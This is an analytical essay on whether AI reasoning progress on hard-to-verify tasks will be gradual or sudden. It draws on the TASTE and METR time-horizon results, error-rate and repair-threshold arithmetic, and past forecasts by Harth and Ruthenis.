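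Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" Tasks Won't Stop AI Progress*, argues that progress carries over to hard-to-verify tasks to some extent, and that people confuse being worse at something with not improving at it. Scores on LMCA have risen steadily, and he projects that models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. On a demanding legal benchmark, GPT-5.4 could not complete any of the tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Todd adds that verifiability is a matter of degree. Developers can use their standard methods on tasks with slow or noisy feedback, but training takes longer.

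The best evidence on the other side comes from TASTE, which is unrelated to TasteVal. Baig and colleagues collected researchers' ratings, then kept 92 pairs of proposals on which experts were likely to agree. People agreed with the resulting labels an estimated 77% of the time, and Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. Almost every other model was near chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at practical tasks.

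Opus 5 also scored highest on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, so skill at judging arguments doesn't seem to guarantee skill at judging proposals, even though neither task has an answer key. But with only 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs of proposals that addressed different questions, which suggests part of its difficulty came from how the test presented the proposals.

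In *TASTE: Can AI Models Judge AI Safety Research Proposals?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one of the benchmark's creators doubts that training for one hard-to-verify test helps much with others, because models would probably be much stronger by now if it did. Redwood Research also thinks that judgment doesn't currently carry over very well between fields.

METR's results are consistent with this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers skills that matter for automating AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

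Both sides mostly compare levels and trends, which can't settle the question. Models could have improved at law because mathematics training carried over, because developers trained them on legal work, or because they learned from more and better text. Redwood Research favors the last explanation for judgment in fields where developers do little reinforcement learning. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to train a model only on checkable problems and measure its judgment of arguments and proposals before and after.

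A few hundred ratings are too few to teach philosophy from scratch, so training the conceptual reasoning judge probably drew out an ability that Qwen already had but didn't normally use. If so, developers may need only a modest number of expert judgments in each field, rather than complete transfer from mathematics. This approach still wouldn't cover questions on which experts disagree. TASTE excludes most of those by design, because there would be no expert consensus to score a model against.

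### What models have done since Harth's post

Harth wrote in February 2025 that models could do "a little bit" of ordinary sequential reasoning. He estimated that DeepSeek's model and OpenAI's o3 could do about four consecutive steps, but admitted this was a guess. His view is out of date, since GPT-5 added more than 2,000 numbers in sequence later that year and models have since written valid plans of more than 200 steps.

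Harth also wrote that models clearly couldn't do long autonomous research, which he thought depends on forming concepts. Models can now do such research in mathematics, as the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis showed. But people had posed that problem and defined its terms, so the result doesn't settle whether models can form important new concepts of their own.

Harth found that on philosophical questions, models summarized popular opinion but couldn't tell good ideas from bad ones. That is no longer true in general, since the best models' ratings of arguments are fairly close to experts' ratings. He added that questions with no ready-made answer usually produced "utter nonsense". But the decision theory part of the Conceptual Reasoning Index consists almost entirely of original questions, and Fable 5 answers 98% of them correctly. They are multiple-choice questions with definite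 answers, though, so they are easier to grade than most philosophy.

His claim that models are worse at reasoning whose steps are hard to verify has held up better. TasteVal is an exception only where feedback is quick, and people still outperform models in the results from TASTE and METR.

Byrnes's claim about building towers of concepts remains largely untested, because in these benchmarks models judge, predict or apply ideas within frameworks that people supplied. One could test it by training a model only on text from before some concept existed, giving it the problems that led people to the concept, and seeing whether it invents something equally useful. If it invented a different concept, an evaluator would again be needed to judge whether that concept was equally useful, which might take years of work with it.

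## Whether better evaluation would make capability jump

Better evaluation could improve reasoning gradually, or it could make little difference up to some threshold and a great deal beyond it. Harth's forecast that human-level AI is probably more than ten years away depends on the improvement being gradual.

### Three pictures of progress

Harth attributes to Yudkowsky and Bostrom the view that the range of human ability is a small part of the scale. In this view, an AI may need decades to reach the bottom of that range, but it then passes the top almost immediately.

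Harth replaces this scale with a count of the dependent steps a system can sustain. In *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, he put the best models of early 2025 at about four steps, which he said was a guess. Reaching even one step requires a thought generator, and building that may be more than half of the total difficulty. After that, he expected models to gain perhaps one reliable step every so many months. He saw no reason to predict a jump, and he estimated that human-level AI was about 15 years away.

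He also allowed for a third possibility, that sustained reasoning is a single trick and models could go from four steps to a thousand in two years. One commenter found this more natural because they saw little difference between reasoning for three steps and for a thousand. They thought AI had a "thought generator overhang", meaning its generator was so far ahead of its assessor that any progress on the latter would bring steep gains.

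### General intelligence as all or nothing

Thane Ruthenis, who writes on AI alignment, expects a different kind of jump. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023) argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. Ruthenis compares this to Turing-completeness, a condition that a set of rules must fully meet to be able to carry out any computation.

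Ruthenis defines general intelligence as the ability to build and use a model of anything, however unfamiliar. A language model can work out 3 + vulpnftj after reading that vulpnftj is −1, because it already has a slot for the name of a variable. On this account, it handles every prompt by filling slots in abstractions it learned in training, and it can't make new abstractions. Harth makes a similar point about concepts.

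The jump might not be visible at first, because the new component could have little computing power or rarely be used. Ruthenis notes that people, similarly, are not generally intelligent when they aren't concentrating. But today's models are already very capable without the component, so Ruthenis worries that the first model to acquire it would have far more computing power than it needed and could pass human ability within a few steps of a single training run.

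The comparison with Turing-completeness supports only part of this. Two universal machines can differ a billionfold in speed, and one that makes frequent errors will fail at long computations even if it is universal. A transformer that writes intermediate tokens is already universal in Merrill and Sabharwal's idealized sense, yet models became reliable over long chains only gradually. The binary view is also hard to test. Ruthenis accepts that an outside observer can barely distinguish a weak general intelligence from a strong system that lacks general intelligence, so steady progress on tests isn't evidence against the binary view.

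### What falling error rates imply

The error arithmetic from earlier gives a more testable answer. If *e′* is the error rate per step that remains after checking, the length of chain that a system completes half the time is

L = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − e′) ≈ 0.69 / e′

The table uses a raw error rate of 1% and an evaluator that wrongly rejects 5% of good steps.

| Share of errors caught | Remaining error rate | Steps completed half the time |
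|---|---|---|
| No checking | 1% | 69 |
| 50% | 0.53% | 131 |
| 90% | 0.11% | About 650 |
| 99% | 0.011% | About 6,500 |
| 99.9% | 0.0011% | About 65,000 |

Halving the share of errors the evaluator misses doubles the length of the chain, whatever the starting point. Raising the share it catches from 90% to 99% therefore makes the chain ten times as long. If developers halved the share of missed errors every six months, the length would double every six months, so it would grow smoothly, with no threshold.

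Halving the generator's error rate has almost the same effect. With a raw error rate of 0.1%, an evaluator that catches 90% of errors extends the chain from about 690 steps to 6,600. The gain is still roughly tenfold, but it adds many more steps than before. For the overhang argument, this means that a strong generator makes a better evaluator more valuable but doesn't make progress abrupt.

By the same formula, Harth's numbers imply an error rate of about 16% per step for completing four steps half the time, and about 0.07% for completing a thousand steps half the time. Going from four steps to a thousand takes about eight doublings, so doing it in two years requires one doubling every three months. Each added step requires a smaller percentage cut in the error rate. Going from four steps to five requires a cut of nearly a fifth, but going from 100 to 101 requires a cut of only 1%.

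Harth expected slow gains because he thought the difficulty would grow exponentially with the length of the argument. If it does, even exponentially growing resources add only a fixed number of steps each year. In the earlier arithmetic, difficulty grows exponentially for a system that checks only its final answer and restarts after a failure, but not for one with reliable checks along the way.

### A threshold where mistakes can be repaired

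A real threshold appears if a system can repair mistakes it has already built on. In the earlier model of repair, a chain goes wrong with probability *e* at each step and recovers with probability *r*. If *r* is at least as large as *e*, the chance of being on course never falls below one half, however long the chain. If *r* is smaller, the chance falls to one half after

L = ln(2e / (e − r)) / −ln(1 − e − r)

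steps. With *e* at 1%, the results are:

| Chance of recovery per step | Steps before success falls to half |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69 |
| 0.5% | 92 |
| 0.9% | 156 |
| 0.99% | 264 |
| 1% or more | No limit |

This threshold would be hard to see coming. Raising the recovery rate from zero to 0.9% only slightly more than doubles the length, and raising it another tenth of a percentage point removes the limit. If reasoning works like this, the single-trick picture is right, and the trick is to repair mistakes slightly faster than one makes them.

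Permanent mistakes, which the system either can't undo or never notices, bring the limit back. If one step in 10,000 introduces a permanent mistake and the system quickly repairs all the others, the chance of success falls to half after roughly 6,900 steps. Crossing the threshold would then raise capability sharply, but only to a new limit, and further progress would again depend smoothly on the rate of permanent mistakes.

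### How METR measures the length of tasks

The closest thing to a measurement of sustained reasoning is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve, which can be written as

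p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*, β sets how steeply success falls, and *h* is the horizon. The horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

METR wants tasks in which later work depends on earlier work, such as debugging a system where each fix reveals a new problem. A thousand one-hour math problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up. Human time is still a very different unit from Harth's steps. GPT-5 summed more than 2,000 numbers in sequence, yet its time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. A single count of steps can't describe both results, because the number of steps a model can complete depends on how hard each one is.

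The horizon reached about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but the measurement was becoming very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The test suite METR (2026) introduced that January had 228 tasks, and only 31 took people eight hours or more. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

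Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. METR (2026) calculated that other reasonable curves would cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to a factor of two. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats human completion times. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the time horizons take to double changed by less than 10% in every version. The growth rate of horizons is therefore much better established than any model's exact horizon.

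Later evaluations of Anthropic's models give no precise values. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on its abilities, though the results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR's November update added longer, more open-ended tasks and, according to Newsroom America, found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

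### Whether agents have a half-life

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work that a task would take a person. Its success rate then halves every time the task gets longer by a fixed amount:

p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is LeCun's formula with human minutes in place of tokens. Ord found that it fit METR's early data well, and took this as a sign that long tasks consist of many parts, and that failing any one of them can fail the whole task. Under this model, an agent is reliable only on tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon. If that horizon were 12 hours, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under four hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes.

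As tasks got longer, people's success rates fell more slowly than the formula predicts. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, which would fit the repair model.

Other evidence suggests that random slips aren't the main cause of agents' failures. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, all six attempts would end the same way on only about 3% of tasks. So GPT-5 mostly failed because some tasks were beyond its ability. A better evaluator could detect those failures, but it couldn't supply the missing ability.

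Task length is also a poor guide to difficulty in part of the range. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems and found that they find two-minute and 30-minute tasks almost equally hard. If their failure rate per minute were constant, they would fail the longer tasks up to 15 times as often. Fithian's result means that moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. A steady rise in ability could therefore look like a jump as models move from 3 to 30 minutes. But the leading models had passed that range by 2025, so this effect can't explain the faster growth since then.

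### The forecasts against the record

One commenter on Harth's post in early 2025 estimated that models could do software tasks that take about an hour and mathematics tasks that take about 30 minutes. The commenter thought these lengths were doubling every four months, or more conservatively every six. At the slower rate, models would be able to do 64-hour mathematics tasks in about three and a half years. Another commenter thought the software estimate was too high and suggested 15 minutes.

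Harth replied that doubling at any fixed interval was implausible. He thought that because people need more than twice as long for twice as many steps, gaining one step at a time would make the horizon grow faster than linearly, but still not exponentially.

The table compares METR's estimates with the commenter's two rates, starting from one hour in February 2025.

| Model and release | METR's estimate | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 6 months |
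|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 2.8 hours | 2.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | About 5 hours | 4.8 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 12 hours | 8 hours | 4 hours |

The faster rate predicted progress well, though by early 2026 it looked too slow. If the horizon had grown by steady additions, as Harth thought, each doubling should have taken longer than the last, but doublings became quicker. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Harth was therefore wrong about software tasks with clear success criteria.

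When METR published its first paper on time horizons in March 2025, Harth predicted that it was "not going to age well". He doubted that the horizon was a reasonable measure of the ability to do long tasks. The trend has held up better than he expected, and METR has since found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from very different starting points. But the test suite ran out of long enough tasks in just over a year, and the horizon is a poor guide to everyday work.

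OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how well agents do tasks that the company's researchers give them. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of the tasks that take people two to four hours. In Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), an extrapolation of METR's trend gives leading models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure from inside OpenAI, which would therefore be about 12 minutes.

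Those two results also fit Ord's model badly. If the failure rate were constant, an agent that succeeds on 46% of three-hour tasks should succeed on 80% of 52-minute tasks. The figures may cover slightly different periods, but agents in real work still seem to fail at many short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as unclear instructions or missing context. Some of the tasks may also have been impossible. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar gap at the research organization Epoch AI, where none of six models met its standard for employees.

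This unevenness fits poorly with the idea that AI passes quickly through the human range. Models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis before they could do a research organization's ordinary work to its own standard, so there is no single point at which they passed people. The speed of progress fits the idea better, since going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours requires 11 doublings, or less than four years at four months each.

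Harth said that two to three years might mostly confirm or refute the single-trick view, which means between early 2027 and early 2028. Progress so far has been nearly as fast as the view requires. Going from one hour to 12 in a year means doubling every 3.3 months, while going from four steps to a thousand in two years means doubling every three months. The comparison is rough because steps may not have grown as fast as human time. Progress also came through a series of models, each moderately better than the last. Greenblatt noted in August 2025 that much larger training runs and much more reinforcement learning had produced no very large jumps.

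There is no sign yet that agents have passed a general repair threshold. If they had, they should do about as well on very long tasks as on moderately long ones of the same kind, but in METR's data success still falls as tasks get longer. Agents may be closer to the threshold on software that is easy to test, since Redwood Research estimated time horizons of months to years for that kind of work.

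### What models can do without writing

When a model answers without a chain of thought, checking written reasoning can't explain a longer horizon. Researchers estimated horizons this way in 2026 with Think Fast, a collection of benchmarks in which models have to answer immediately. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, with a confidence interval from under one minute to about an hour.

GPT-6 Astra did much better. It scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 benchmarks, which left too few hard questions to estimate its time horizon reliably. The researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that it would fail them completely. This gave a horizon of 8 minutes to an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. Without the imaginary benchmarks, the estimate was 2.5 hours, so the result depends heavily on the assumption.

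The scores on individual benchmarks are more reliable. In one, the model follows a chain of up to ten lookups, where each result determines the next. GPT-5.5 got 63% of these right and Astra got all of them. By this simple measure, Astra can do more dependent steps without writing anything than Harth thought the best models of early 2025 could do with a chain of thought. On competition mathematics, Astra scored 77% and GPT-5.5 scored 39%.

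The researchers also added meaningless text to the prompt, consisting of numbers counting up from one. Counting to 500 raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 points. The numbers contain no judgement of any step, so the gain must come from the extra computation the network does while reading them. Part of the benefit of a chain of thought may also come from computation rather than checking, though the network could be using some of that computation to check itself internally.

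### Better steps or better checks

The time horizon can't show whether a model makes fewer mistakes or catches more of them. By the half-success formula, a system with a 0.1% error rate and no evaluator has about the same time horizon as one with a 1% error rate and an evaluator that catches 90% of errors.

The evidence for better steps is fairly direct. Astra's gains on Think Fast came without any written checks. When Kang and colleagues trained models on chains containing several candidate answers, nearly all the improvement came from better first answers. But both results concern short problems, where there is less need to recover from mistakes.

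Checks seem to matter more for long tasks. A program can score success on METR's tasks, and many of them let an agent run its code and see what fails. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores. Similarly, Redwood estimates that horizons are about 20 times as long on software that is easy to check. In these cases, much of the evaluation comes from the task, and models have become better at using it.

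Training explains part of the recent speedup, but it's unclear which ability improved, because reinforcement learning rewards correct results and so strengthens both good steps and successful repairs. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth in early 2026 at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts that it will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. AI's contribution to research may be another cause. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research.

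Models' judgement has improved but remains a weakness when the task supplies no check. On an open-ended research problem, METR saw Mythos 5 make poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritize. Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. At OpenAI, agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, but according to OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* post (2026), people still judge which ideas and results to pursue.
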